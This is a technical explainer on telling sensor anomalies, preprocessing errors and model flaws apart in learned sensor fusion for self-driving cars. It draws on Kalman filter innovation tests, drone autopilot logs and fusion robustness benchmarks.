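# Diagnosing failures of learned sensor fusion: telling sensor anomalies, preprocessing errors and model flaws apart

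## The parts of a fusion system and the three kinds of cause

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings. Self-driving cars and many mobile robots depend on it because each kind of sensor data (each modality) lacks information that another can provide. A camera records colour, edges and lettering but not distance. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and returns a precise but sparse cloud of 3D points without colour. Radar returns are sparser still, but they include the speed of whatever reflected them. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025) rates radar highly in fog and both camera and lidar as poor.

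Engineers used to write the rules for combining these data by hand. Increasingly, a neural network, called a learned fusion network, learns them in training. The robotaxi company Waymo describes one in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). It merges camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects, semantic labels and embeddings (lists of learned values for later parts of the system).

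Fusion systems sometimes miss an object or misplace it. The cause may lie in a sensor, in the network, or in the preprocessing, which covers every step between the raw sensor record and the network's input. The wrong output alone rarely shows which. For example, a pedestrian in a dark coat might step into the road at dusk, 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A network merges the data from the car's cameras and lidar, but the list of detected objects doesn't include the pedestrian. To find out why, an engineer has to know what happened to the data between the sensors and that list.

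### One frame, from sensor to detection

The cars that recorded nuScenes, a public driving dataset widely used to train and compare fusion networks, are a convenient example. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes each car as having six cameras, five radars and a spinning lidar. Each camera took 12 images a second at 1600 × 900 pixels. The lidar swept 32 beams around the car 20 times a second. The recording system applied automatic exposure and JPEG compression even to the "raw" images.

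The next step is time-stamping. A lidar rotation takes 50 milliseconds and a camera exposure almost no time, so the cars triggered each camera as the lidar swept across the centre of that camera's view. The image's timestamp is the trigger time and the lidar sweep's is the end of the rotation, so a well-matched image and sweep can have timestamps up to 50 milliseconds apart. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels 70 centimetres. Motion compensation uses the car's estimated position to correct for this. Each camera takes 12 images for every 20 lidar sweeps, so some sweeps have no matching image.

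Calibration determines a camera's intrinsic parameters, which describe its lens and image sensor, and its extrinsic parameters, which give its position and angle on the car. With both, software can work out which ray a pixel lies along and express camera and lidar data in one coordinate frame fixed to the car.

The network in *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the remaining steps. Its preprocessing reduces each image to 256 × 704 pixels and sorts the lidar points into small boxes (voxels) 7.5 centimetres wide. Pipelines of this kind also normalize the pixel values, shifting and scaling them to the range used in training. Separate encoders for the images and the lidar points then turn the prepared data into features, which are grids of learned values. The image grid has only 32 × 88 cells per camera. A person 1.7 metres tall at 30 metres is about 65 pixels tall in the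 original image, about 30 after the reduction, and about four cells tall in this grid.

The camera features do not yet include distance. For each cell of the camera feature map, the network predicts the probability of each of 118 distances, from 1 to 60 metres in half-metre steps. It then places a copy of the feature at each distance along the ray, weighted by that probability. Six cameras yield about two million such points. The network projects them onto a grid on the ground plane, with cells that might be 40 centimetres wide, and pools the points that share a cell. It also flattens the lidar features onto this plane. The results are called bird's-eye-view features, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls this representation the workhorse of feature-level fusion.

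The system merges the two grids by stacking them. Because the predicted distances are imprecise, the same pedestrian may appear in slightly different cells in each grid, so a few convolution layers mix neighbouring cells to compensate for local misalignment. Detection heads then use the merged grid to map the likely centres of objects and estimate their size, heading and velocity, with a separate head for the centre map. The system misses the pedestrian if the centre map stays below the reporting threshold at just the spot where the pedestrian is.

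### Where the sensors' data meet

Liu and colleagues use intermediate fusion, which merges features. Early fusion merges the data before any encoder, and late fusion merges finished detections. Wei and colleagues write all three with the same functions. In the table, D₁ and D₂ are the data from two sensors, E extracts features, H turns features into an output, and G merges its inputs.

| Type | Order of operations | What exists for each sensor before the merge |
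|---|---|---|
| Early | H(E(G(D₁, D₂))) | its data |
| Intermediate | H(G(E(D₁), E(D₂))) | its data and a grid of learned features |
| Late | G(H(E(D₁)), H(E(D₂))) | its data, its features and its own list of objects |

Only late fusion produces a separate, readable output for each sensor. An engineer could check whether the lidar detector had found the pedestrian but the camera detector had missed it. That would narrow the search to one modality but not to one cause, because a dirty lens, a wrongly resized image and a weak camera network can all make the camera detector miss a pedestrian.

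*Li-ViP3D++* (2026) notes that a standard argument for modular designs is that errors are easier to attribute. But it also notes that errors accumulate from module to module, and that the interfaces usually pass on only a few quantities, such as position and speed. Late fusion can discard a faint trace of the pedestrian in the image and another in the point cloud, even though the two together might have been enough for a detection.

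Wei and colleagues call feature-level fusion the most widely used method today, and its gains over a single sensor are large. Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained a camera stream and a lidar stream separately and then together in *BEVFusion*, a different network from Liu's of the same name. They measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more objects near their true positions with fewer false alarms. With one choice of lidar stream, the camera alone scored 27.1, the lidar alone 57.1 and the two together 64.2. These results do not include a comparison with late fusion, so they do not show how much accuracy an engineer would lose by insisting on separate outputs.

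Intermediate designs also differ in how much they let an engineer inspect. Liang and colleagues point out that many earlier networks used the lidar points to look up the matching image features. If the lidar failed, the network lost the camera's contribution too, so the fault would have looked like a failure of both sensors. In their own network, the camera and lidar streams run independently until they merge. The network in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) goes further and has a camera decoder, a lidar decoder and a combined one, so an engineer can draw the boxes from each side by side. Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, keeps the modalities apart for longer. In its *True Redundancy*, a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel each build a full model of the surroundings.

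### Three causes, each with its own reference

To call something a fault is to compare it with how it should have been, and the three causes need three different comparisons.

A sensor anomaly is a sensor record that differs from what a healthy sensor would have recorded in the same scene. A preprocessing error is a transformation of correct sensor data that departs from what the specification or the training pipeline requires. If the two disagree, for instance about the order of the colour channels, following the specification would cause an error, because the network's weights were fitted to data prepared by the training code. A model flaw is a wrong output from correctly prepared inputs, within the conditions the developers specified for the network.

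ISO 21448 (2022), the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, uses the term operational design domain for the conditions under which a driving system is designed to function, and adds in a note that "designed" here means "specified". It distinguishes a performance insufficiency, which is a limit of technical capability, from an insufficiency of specification, where the specification is inadequate or incomplete. One example of the second is an uncommon road sign that the system cannot handle because the specification doesn't mention it.

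The same distinction applies to the missed pedestrian. If the specification covers dusk, the miss can be a model flaw. If it covers only daylight, the question is why the car was driving itself at dusk. If it omits dusk by oversight, the specification is incomplete. The network, its inputs and its output are the same in all three cases, so the word "flaw" has no fixed meaning without a stated reference.

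ISO distinguishes functional insufficiencies from the hardware and software faults covered by an older standard, ISO 26262, and ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), a specification for AI in cars, keeps this distinction. But ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults. The distinction is partly a convention, and some cases are borderline.

A healthy camera in smoke records a grey image. *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) counts healthy sensors whose data is degraded by their environment among the sources of anomalous data, along with faulty sensors, cyberattacks and faults elsewhere in the vehicle. But if a sensor anomaly is a departure from what a healthy unit would record, there is none here, because any working camera would have recorded the same grey. Suppose the specification includes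 smoke. If the lidar still returned usable points from the pedestrian, the network should have used them, and the miss is a model flaw. If the smoke hid the pedestrian from both sensors, the miss is still a model flaw by definition, but that label is misleading because retraining can't recover what neither sensor recorded. The remedy is another sensor or a narrower specification.

**Calibration shifted by a knock.** A parking bump turns the front camera by one degree. The images stay sharp and the code runs as before, but the stored extrinsic parameters no longer match the camera's orientation. Liu and colleagues compute the grid cell of every camera point in advance and state that they assume a fixed calibration, so their network would keep placing features according to the old angle. At 30 metres, one degree shifts them sideways by 52 centimetres, more than the width of a 40-centimetre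 cell. It is more useful to classify this as a preprocessing error with a mechanical origin than as a sensor anomaly, because the image is sound and only its placement is wrong. It would be a sensor anomaly if the mounting bracket counted as part of the "healthy unit".

KITTI, a dataset from 2012, contains no rain or night scenes, according to Caesar and colleagues; in nuScenes, 19.4% of the annotated frames show rain and 11.6% show night. For a network trained only on KITTI, a wet street is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike its training data. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, observe that a network can give a wrong answer on such an input even when its code and hardware work correctly. Whether this counts as a model flaw depends on the specification, not the training set. It is a flaw, caused by the developers' choice of training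 data, if they specified that the system should work in rain. If they specified only dry roads, the car was outside its operational design domain.

### Three accounts of the missed pedestrian

Suppose the developers specified city streets by day, dusk and night, in dry or wet weather. Each cause then has a plausible story.

In the sensor's case, a film of dirt on the lidar window weakens the laser pulses. The pedestrian's dark coat reflects little light, so its returns are too weak for the receiver to register, and the point cloud has a gap where the pedestrian stands. Even with a clean window, only two or three of the lidar's 32 beams, which are spread over 40 degrees vertically, would strike a person at 30 metres.

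A preprocessing error could begin with a software update that stamps the camera images 100 milliseconds late. Motion compensation then uses the wrong position for the car, and the camera features end up 1.4 metres, or three or four cells, away from the lidar points. The layers that compensate for small misalignments may not be able to correct one this large.

In a model flaw, both records are sound and the preprocessing is correct. People in dark coats at dusk were rare in the training data, so the network gives the right spot a score just under the threshold.

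In each case, the output shows the same empty patch of road. Zhao and colleagues point out that one symptom can have several sources, and that the symptom alone is commonly not enough to tell them apart. Causes can also combine. ISO uses the term "multiple-point functional insufficiency" for a weakness that leads to hazardous behaviour only together with weaknesses elsewhere. For example, a slightly dim lidar and a network that depends heavily on lidar at dusk might together cause the car to miss a pedestrian it would have detected with either problem alone. Looking for a single cause would then be a mistake.

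### Detecting a fault and identifying it

Antonante and colleagues distinguish fault detection, which establishes that something has failed, from fault identification, which establishes which part has failed. Zhao and colleagues use control engineering terms, in which locating the fault is called fault isolation and identification means determining its type, severity or cause. In a Kalman filter, an older fusion method, the innovation (the gap between a measurement and the filter's prediction of it) helps to both detect and locate faults. A learned fusion network does not produce this quantity by default.

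Detecting a failure is sometimes enough. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks each proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws. Such a layer can block a dangerous path without identifying which sensor or stage went wrong.

The vehicle needs to identify which part failed when its response depends on that. Amnon Shashua of Mobileye argues that a car with independent channels can keep driving safely after one fails, whereas a car that fuses its sensors at a low level must stop driving immediately. Shashua is defending his own company's design, and his argument assumes that the car can identify which channel has failed. If one channel reports a pedestrian and the other an empty road, the disagreement shows that there is a fault but not which channel it is in.

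Engineers need identification to choose a remedy, such as cleaning the lidar window, correcting a timestamp or adding training scenes at dusk. Fault statistics also help them decide where to focus their effort. Investigators and regulators need identification to reconstruct an accident and assign responsibility, perhaps among a sensor supplier, the firm that integrated the system and the team that trained the network. Antonante and colleagues add that the vehicle mostly needs information about which outputs are unreliable, while designers and regulators learn more from knowing which module failed. It is harder to establish which module failed, because a test can check an output directly but can rarely measure whether a module is failing. An investigator has far more time to do this than the car had, but can use only the data that the car saved.

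## How a fault is located in a Kalman filter

A Kalman filter repeatedly estimates a changing quantity, such as the distance to the car ahead. It predicts the quantity from a model of how it changes, compares the prediction with each new measurement, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement. Rudolf Kálmán published the method in 1960, and it soon became a standard tool in navigation and tracking. It suits diagnosis because it computes a separate prediction error for every sensor and how large that error should normally be.

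### One cycle of the filter

The simplest filter has a single unknown, the range x to an object ahead. It stores an estimate of x and a variance P, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. When a measurement z arrives, the filter goes through these steps:

| Step | Equation |
|---|---|
| Predict the range | x⁻ = x + uΔt |
| Predict its variance | P⁻ = P + Q |
| Subtract the prediction from the measurement | ν = z − x⁻ |
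| Compute the expected variance of ν | S = P⁻ + R |
| Compute the weight of the measurement | K = P⁻ / S |
| Correct the range and its variance | x = x⁻ + Kν and P = (1 − K)P⁻ |

Here u is the range's rate of change and Δt is the time since the last cycle. Q is the uncertainty the motion model adds in that time, and R is the variance of the sensor's noise. The difference ν, called the innovation, contains both the prediction's error and the measurement's error. In a healthy system these errors are independent, so their variances add up to S.

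If the noise is Gaussian and nothing has failed, ν²/S is the square of a standard normal variable, so it follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. It stays below 3.84 in 95% of cases, and a larger value may indicate a fault. Real tracking filters also estimate speed and direction, so their equations use vectors and matrices instead of single numbers. *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems* (Willsky, 1984) gives the equations in that form. The test then uses νᵀS⁻¹ν, and its threshold depends on how many quantities the sensor measures.

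### A camera that disagrees

Suppose the filter predicts a range of 20.0 m with a variance of 0.25. The radar reads 20.3 m, and its noise variance is also 0.25. S is therefore 0.50 and the statistic is 0.3²/0.50 = 0.18, well below the threshold of 3.84. The camera reads 23.0 m with a noise variance of 0.75. Its S is 1.00 and its statistic is 3.0²/1.00 = 9.0, far above the threshold. A camera without a fault would produce a value this large about once in 370 measurements.

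Either a camera fault or a bad prediction could have caused the camera's innovation. The radar agrees with the prediction and differs from the camera by 2.7 m, so the provisional conclusion is that the camera is at fault. Comparing the two sensors without the prediction gives a statistic of 2.7²/(0.25 + 0.75) = 7.3, which is also too high. An engineer should check the camera channel first.

If both sensors had read 23.0 m, the radar's statistic would have been 18.0 and the camera's still 9.0. Because the sensors would have agreed with each other, the motion model would be the likely source of the fault. For example, the filter might assume constant speeds while the car brakes at 6 m/s² for one second without a measurement from either sensor. The gap ahead would then be 3 m longer than predicted, and both readings would be right.

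This reasoning works only with more than one source for the same quantity. Lou, Willsky and Verghese (1985), in *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems*, point out that every failure detection method relies on redundancy, meaning relations that should hold among the measured variables. In the example, two sensors and a motion model give three values for one range. Without the radar, the 3 m gap would still reveal a fault, but the engineer couldn't tell whether the camera or the prediction was wrong.

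Many filters also protect their estimates by discarding measurements that fail the test. If the filter accepted the camera's reading, it would give the reading a weight of 0.25 and shift the range estimate by 75 centimetres.

A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more faults. At 3.84, one healthy measurement in twenty fails the test, so a camera that delivers 12 images a second, like those on the nuScenes cars, would set off a false alarm about every 1.7 seconds. At 10.83, only one healthy measurement in a thousand fails, but the camera's 3 m error passes.

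### Patterns over time

A test on single measurements misses small faults. Suppose the camera reads 1 m too far in every frame. Its noise variance is three times the radar's, so it gets a third of the radar's weight. The estimate settles 0.25 m too far out, and the camera's innovations then average +0.75 m and the radar's −0.25 m. An innovation of 0.75 m gives a statistic of only 0.56, so the alarm will rarely sound. But a healthy filter's innovations average zero and are uncorrelated from one cycle to the next, so the mean of 20 camera innovations would lie within 0.44 m of zero 95% of the time. A mean of 0.75 m is well outside that range, and a constant offset like this suggests a bias.

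A delay produces an offset that varies with closing speed. If the camera's timestamps are 0.1 seconds late and the car is closing on an object at 15 m/s, each reading is 1.5 m too far. The error falls to 0.5 m at 5 m/s, disappears when the gap is steady, and changes sign when the object is pulling away. An engineer can therefore tell a delay from a bias by plotting the camera's innovations against closing speed. A bias shifts the whole line up or down, while a delay tilts it. The plot understates the size of either error because the filter's estimate absorbs part of it.

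An error in the motion model pushes the innovations of both sensors in the same direction, whereas a bias in one sensor pushes them apart. The motion-model error also tends to appear during braking, acceleration or turns, and to fade once the filter has caught up.

Willsky describes a systematic way to use such patterns, called the generalized likelihood ratio method. In a linear system, a fault adds a fixed pattern, or signature, multiplied by the fault's size, to the ordinary random innovations. The signature depends on the type of fault and when it began, and engineers can calculate it in advance. During operation, the software correlates the recent innovations with the signature for each fault type and possible start time. It reports the combination with the highest likelihood if that likelihood exceeds a threshold, and also estimates the fault's size.

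A detector can catch a fault that doesn't exactly match the signature it was designed for. In Willsky's experience, a detector designed for biases also responded to changes in a sensor's gain, because a gain error resembles a bias that varies with the quantity measured. The alarm was useful in these cases, although the estimated size of the "bias" was meaningless.

Another approach runs several Kalman filters side by side, each built on a different hypothesis, such as "no fault" or "the camera has a bias". The filter whose hypothesis is right should have the smallest innovations relative to S. Bayes' rule converts the innovations into a probability for each hypothesis. Willsky notes that after a long period without faults, the probability of a fault can round down to zero and never recover, so designers keep it above a floor between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵.

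### From flight control to drone logs

Willsky traces the use of chi-square and whiteness tests on a Kalman filter's innovations to a 1971 paper by Mehra and Peschon. A whiteness test checks that successive innovations are uncorrelated. Willsky's *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975; published in *Automatica* in 1976) compared such tests with filters designed to be sensitive to particular failures and with models of systems that jump from one condition to another. The survey concentrated on linear systems.

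Much of this work was for aircraft whose control systems would reorganize themselves after a failure. In *A Dual-Mode Generalized Likelihood Ratio Approach to Self-Reorganizing Digital Flight Control System*, Bueno, Chow and colleagues reported simulations they ran for NASA in 1975 on a simplified model of an F-8 jet with two state variables, pitch rate and angle of attack. They added momentary and lasting disturbances to either the aircraft's motion or a sensor, and their detectors caught most faults of practical interest immediately.

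False alarms were more common than theory predicted. At the lowest threshold, the calculated probability was 8.2% per time step, but distinct false alarms occurred at 10 to 15% of steps. These figures come from only two runs per detector, though the group also saw one bad data point set off several alarms in a row, which is a plausible explanation for the excess. Raising the threshold removed nearly all the false alarms but made the smallest lasting sensor errors, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, very hard to detect.

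Bueno and colleagues also expected difficulty telling a sudden change in the aircraft's motion from a lasting sensor error of similar size. In the range example, suppose the camera is the only sensor, and its readings jump by 3 m and stay there. With a constant weight of 0.25, the innovations will be 3.0 m, then 2.25 m, then 1.69 m, shrinking as the estimate catches up. They will be the same whether the camera has acquired a 3 m bias or the object has really moved 3 m. The innovations alone therefore cannot separate the two cases, but a second sensor can. Jombo, Zhang and Lu (2024), in *Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, still call separating sensor faults from faults in the machine itself the most significant challenge in their field.

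Drone autopilots now routinely use innovation tests. PX4, an open-source autopilot, combines its sensors in an extended Kalman filter, a version for nonlinear systems. Accelerometers and gyroscopes drive the prediction, and the other sensors correct it. For each kind of measurement, PX4 logs the innovation, its variance and a test ratio, which is the innovation divided by the largest value the filter will accept. The ratios stay below 0.5 in normal flight, apart from occasional spikes. The filter rejects a measurement if its ratio exceeds 1. ArduPilot is another open-source autopilot. Its *EKF2 Estimation System* describes separate ratios for GPS velocity, GPS position, barometer and magnetometer, and gives values under 0.3 as typical of good sensors.

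When a drone's position estimate diverges, the position and velocity ratios may exceed 1 whatever the cause. Engineers have to look at what else changed. The PX4 manual lists these patterns:

| Cause | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| Strong vibration | Vertical as well as horizontal innovations grow, while the magnetometer ratio barely changes |
| Gyroscope bias | The estimated bias shifts by more than about 3 degrees per second in flight; the magnetometer ratio may rise sharply, but height is normally unaffected |
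| Wrong heading | The velocity ratio rises quickly once the drone starts moving; height is normally unaffected |
| Poor GPS accuracy | Innovations grow along with the speed error that the receiver itself reports |
| Loss of GPS | The velocity and position ratios go flat |

In one logged flight, a hovering drone began to drift and the pilot had to bring it back by hand. The velocity ratio had risen above 1, which meant that the GPS velocity disagreed with the other sensors. At the same moment, the receiver's estimate of its own accuracy had worsened. This evidence matters because it did not depend on the filter's prediction. According to the manual, GPS was probably at fault.

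Height errors are a real counterpart to the case in which both range sensors read 23 m. If the innovations for vertical speed and height have the same sign and the height ratio exceeds 1, the manual attributes the error to the inertial prediction, usually because vibration has corrupted the accelerometer data. The autopilot also logs vibration directly, but vibration close to the sensor's sampling frequency can produce a false offset that does not appear in those measurements and can be detected only through its effects on navigation and the innovations.

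PX4 can also run several filters at once. A drone with two inertial units and two magnetometers can run four, one for each pairing, and the autopilot selects the filter whose data are most consistent. This can isolate a sensor that is stuck, saturated or suddenly biased. With a single filter, the autopilot chooses among duplicate inertial units and magnetometers before the data reach the filter, which protects against a sensor that stops sending data but not against one that sends wrong values.

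### When the test misleads

**Wrong noise variances.** The statistic is reliable only if S is correct. If the engineers had set the camera's noise variance to 4.0 instead of 0.75, S would be 4.25 and the 3 m error would score 2.1 and pass. If they had set it to 0.1, about a quarter of healthy camera readings would fail. Wrong variances also distort the weight K. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* explains that the size of each correction depends on the assumed ratio between the estimate's error and the measurement's. Engineers can check the variances on a log from a healthy drive, where the statistic should average about 1. If it averages 4, the assumed variances are too small or the model is poor.

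Engineers sometimes loosen the test deliberately. To help a drone cope with vibration, the PX4 manual suggests doubling the limit for the main height sensor's innovations and raising the assumed accelerometer noise. It warns that these changes make the filter more sensitive to errors in GPS vertical velocity and air pressure. An innovation log is therefore hard to interpret without the settings the autopilot was using at the time.

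**Slow drift.** If a fault grows slowly enough, the estimate can follow it. If the readings drift by 1 cm per measurement in the camera-only filter with a weight of 0.25, the innovation settles at 4 cm, where each correction matches the drift, and the statistic is 0.0016. At ten measurements a second, the range estimate is about 3 m wrong after half a minute, an error that gave a statistic of 9.0 when it arrived all at once.

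A healthy second sensor limits the damage, since the two sensors' readings will eventually diverge. But the filter may also explicitly estimate one sensor's bias. PX4, for example, estimates the barometer's drift using GPS height as a drift-free reference. If the GPS height did drift, the filter could wrongly attribute the discrepancy to the barometer.

Agreement between sensors is evidence that they are correct only if they can fail independently. If the camera and the radar share a clock that timestamps measurements 0.1 seconds too late, both will overestimate the distance by 1.5 m at a closing speed of 15 m/s. The innovations will make the motion model look faulty, although the cause is a preprocessing error. A fault present from the start is even harder to diagnose, because there is no healthy estimate to compare the measurements with. PX4 can't automatically detect faulty GPS data when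 the drone starts up, so the operator has to notice that the position on the map is wrong.

**A false assumption in the model.** An accurate sensor can also be judged faulty. When a drone climbs a slope at a constant height above the ground, its downward range finder gives a constant reading while the accelerometers register a climb. The model wrongly assumes that the ground is flat, so the range finder fails the test. If the drone has other sources of height, the autopilot declares the range finder faulty after five seconds. Lou and colleagues point out that failure detection is no more robust than the relations it depends on, and those relations always contain some model error.

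The equations assume that z comes from the object the filter is tracking, but on a road with many objects, the software can match a measurement to the wrong one. If another car is 3 m beyond the tracked one, the camera's 23.0 m may be an accurate measurement of that other car. Trackers often use the innovation test to make the match, so they may discard a faulty reading as clutter or start a new track from it, without flagging a possible fault.

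Matching matters even more for the missed pedestrian from the opening example. An innovation requires both a prediction and a measurement. If the lidar had tracked the pedestrian but the camera had not, the log would contain a track without camera measurements. If neither sensor had ever reported the pedestrian, there would be no track or prediction, and so no innovation to test.

### When the measurement comes from a neural network

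A camera doesn't record distance, so software has to estimate the range from the image. In a modern car, that software is usually a neural network. A Kalman filter can still combine the network's estimate with the radar's measurement. PX4 does something similar when it accepts position, velocity or heading from an external vision system, with an uncertainty that either comes with each measurement or is taken from the settings. This is late fusion, and the filter still has a separate innovation for each channel.

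But the camera channel now includes the camera, the preprocessing and the network, and the filter receives only a distance and a variance. Dirt on the lens could have blurred the image. A preprocessing error could have made the image 13% too small, so that a car 20 m away looked as small as one at 23 m. Or the network could have misjudged an unusual vehicle in a good image. In all three cases the innovation is 3.0 m and the statistic is 9.0.

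Patterns in the innovations over time can suggest the source of a fault. An image of the wrong size should produce an error proportional to range, and a wrong timestamp should produce one proportional to closing speed. These patterns are only hints, because a network can also learn to overestimate distances in proportion to range. A network's errors may also be less independent from frame to frame than sensor noise. A network that misjudges a vehicle in one frame is likely to misjudge it in the next, so 20 consecutive innovations may contain much less independent evidence than the calculation for a bias assumed. If the network supplies its own variance, overconfidence makes S too small, and underconfidence can make S so large that errors go undetected.

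The test therefore locates the fault in the camera channel, so the engineer can leave the radar and the motion model for later. To find the cause within that channel, the engineer needs the recorded image, the preprocessed input and the network's output.

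## Why a learned fusion network offers no comparable test

When a camera network passes a distance estimate to a Kalman filter, the filter still computes one innovation per sensor. Most learned fusion networks merge the sensors' data earlier, as features, so they never produce a separate distance for each sensor. Several things stop an engineer from rebuilding the filter's test, and each affects a different part of it.

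### No predicted measurement

A filter predicts a measurement with an observation model, a function that turns the estimated state into the reading a sensor should give. This function is trivial for a radar range, but for a camera it would have to produce an image. A nuScenes image has 1600 × 900 pixels with three colour values each, or about 4.3 million numbers, and a list of objects with their positions, sizes and speeds determines very few of them. The list doesn't include the colour of a pedestrian's coat, the shop fronts in the background or the glare on the road.

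Kloss, Martius and Bohg (2020) write in *How to Train Your Differentiable Filter* that it is often hard to find a model that predicts raw sensor signals without strong assumptions. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2020) write in *Multimodal Sensor Fusion with Differentiable Filters* that learning such a model from data is underdetermined and prone to overfitting. A fusion network avoids this difficulty because it only maps sensor data to objects. It does not predict the image or point cloud that those objects would produce, so there is no prediction to compare with the real data and no residual. There is also no S to specify how large the residual should normally be.

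### Readable values without declared meanings

An engineer can stop a neural network after any layer and print every number in it, but those numbers have no defined meaning. In the range filter, an innovation of 3.0 means that the camera read 3 metres farther than predicted. A value of 3.0 in channel 17 of a bird's-eye-view cell, by contrast, has no unit, and no specification gives its correct value.

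Even the channel's number is arbitrary. Swapping channels 17 and 42, along with the matching weights in the next layer, would leave every output the same. A retrained network may therefore hold similar information in different channels, so values recorded from the old network during healthy operation can't serve as a reference for the new one.

Some internal values do have a declared meaning. Liu's BEVFusion predicts a probability for each of 118 distances along a camera ray, and an engineer can compare these predictions with the distances the lidar measures. But this comparison covers only the camera branch, up to the point where its features enter the grid.

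### Reliance that clean training data leave open

A Kalman filter calculates the weight of each measurement from variances. A fusion network's reliance on each sensor comes out of training, and the training data may not determine it. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, show this with a linear example. The quantity to predict is

y = c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃.

One sensor records z₁ and z₃, and the other records z₂ and z₃. The model can take z₃ from either sensor, with weights g₁ and g₂. Any pair with g₁ + g₂ = c₃ gives a perfect answer on clean data.

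Let c₁ = c₂ = 1 and c₃ = 10. If the model assigns 1 of the shared weight c₃ to the first sensor and 9 to the second, an error of 1 in both of the first sensor's values shifts the output by 2, while the same error in the second sensor shifts it by 10. With an even split, the shift is 6 for either sensor. No test on clean data can distinguish these two models, though one of them depends heavily on a single sensor. Kim and Ghosh add that the standard least-squares solution gives the even split. A deep network has no such formula, so an engineer has to measure the split.

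Measuring how much a deep network relies on each sensor once isn't enough, because the network's layers are nonlinear and its reliance on each sensor changes with the scene. It might depend on its cameras at noon and on its lidar at dusk. A Kalman filter's weights also change from cycle to cycle, but its log can include each weight and the variances that produced it.

### Effects that do not add up

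When a linear filter processes two sensors together, it adds K₁ν₁ + K₂ν₂ to its prediction, so an engineer can read off how many centimetres each sensor moved the estimate. Once a network has merged its features, the engineer usually can't separate the sensors' contributions in this way.

A unit in a fusion network might add a camera feature and a lidar feature, subtract 1, and output zero if the result is negative. With both features at 0.6, it outputs 0.2. Removing either feature reduces the output to zero, so each sensor appears to account for the whole 0.2. If dirt on the lidar window lowers the lidar feature to 0.3, the output falls to zero, and the camera's contribution disappears although nothing is wrong with the camera. A real network contains millions of such interactions, and when two faults occur at once, it is also unclear how to divide the blame between them.

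### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

The statistic ν²/S grows as a measurement departs from its prediction, whatever the reason. A typical detection head computes its confidence score by adding up weighted features and mapping the sum to a value between 0 and 1, so a sum of 4 becomes 0.98 and a sum of −4 becomes 0.02. This calculation does not measure how far the input lies from the training data, so an out-of-distribution input can produce an extreme score as easily as a familiar one.

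For the missed pedestrian, the low score is misleading because a score of 0.02 at the pedestrian's position looks exactly like the score of an empty road. The robustness benchmarks for fusion networks don't show how often this happens, because they mostly measure accuracy rather than confidence.

### Different faults, similar losses

The benchmarks show how poorly a network's output separates one cause from another. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2022) wrote software that adds simulated faults to clean driving data. They applied seven kinds of fault, one at a time, to nuScenes and Waymo's public dataset and left the correct answers unchanged. To simulate misalignment, they randomly shifted each camera's stored calibration and turned it by up to 5 degrees. For dirty lenses, they photographed mud spots on a transparent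 film and pasted them onto the images. For timing faults, they replaced half the new frames with repeats of old ones.

The table gives mean average precision on nuScenes for three fusion networks, PointAugmenting, MVX-Net and TransFusion. The range for a missing camera covers six cases, one for each camera.

| Simulated fault | PointAugmenting | MVX-Net | TransFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 61.0 | 66.9 |
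| Cameras misaligned with lidar | 43.6 | 50.8 | 66.5 |
| One camera missing | 41.3–45.8 | 45.8–55.2 | 65.3–66.4 |
| Dirt on the lenses | 40.7 | 45.5 | 65.5 |
| Half the camera frames stale | 42.1 | 48.3 | 65.9 |
| Half the lidar frames stale | 25.3 | 35.2 | 33.4 |
| Lidar points dropped from objects, with 50% probability | 21.3 | 34.0 | 34.6 |
| Lidar view cut to 120 degrees | 13.3 | 17.6 | 20.3 |
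| No lidar points | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Misalignment lowered MVX-Net's accuracy by 10.2 points, and losing one camera lowered it by 5.8 to 15.2 points, depending on the camera. Misalignment is a preprocessing error that leaves the images intact, while a lost camera is a sensor anomaly, yet you can't tell them apart by the loss of accuracy. The lidar faults overlap in the same way. MVX-Net scored 35.2 with stale frames, which a faulty computer or cable can cause, and 34.0 with missing returns from objects. On Waymo's data, TransFusion scored 30.2 with stale lidar frames and the same with a narrowed lidar view.

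An engineer couldn't identify the cause of a failure by comparing the drop in score with a table of typical drops, because the size of the drop also depends on the data. On Waymo's dataset, misalignment lowered MVX-Net's score by 4.8 points, while a missing camera lowered it by only 0.8 to 2.6.

These scores are averages over thousands of frames, so two faults with equal scores can still produce different patterns of error. A missing front camera should harm detection mainly ahead of the car, whereas a narrowed lidar view harms it at the sides and rear. An engineer might recognize the pattern with enough annotated frames, but not from a single missed pedestrian.

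### One dominant sensor

The last row of the table shows that with no lidar points, all three networks detected nothing on either dataset, although every camera was working. The objects were visible in the nuScenes images, since DETR3D, a network that uses only cameras, scored 34.9 on them. An engineer who saw only the fusion networks' output would suspect that the whole system, or at least both kinds of sensor, had failed.

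TransFusion has the opposite problem. Misaligned cameras lower its score by only 0.4 points and dirty lenses by 1.4. Yu and colleagues suspect that it withstands camera faults because it makes little use of the cameras, which improve its score only slightly. An engineer who watched only its detections could miss a badly calibrated camera for months. So when one sensor dominates a network, a fault in that sensor can look like a general collapse, while a fault in another may barely change the detections.

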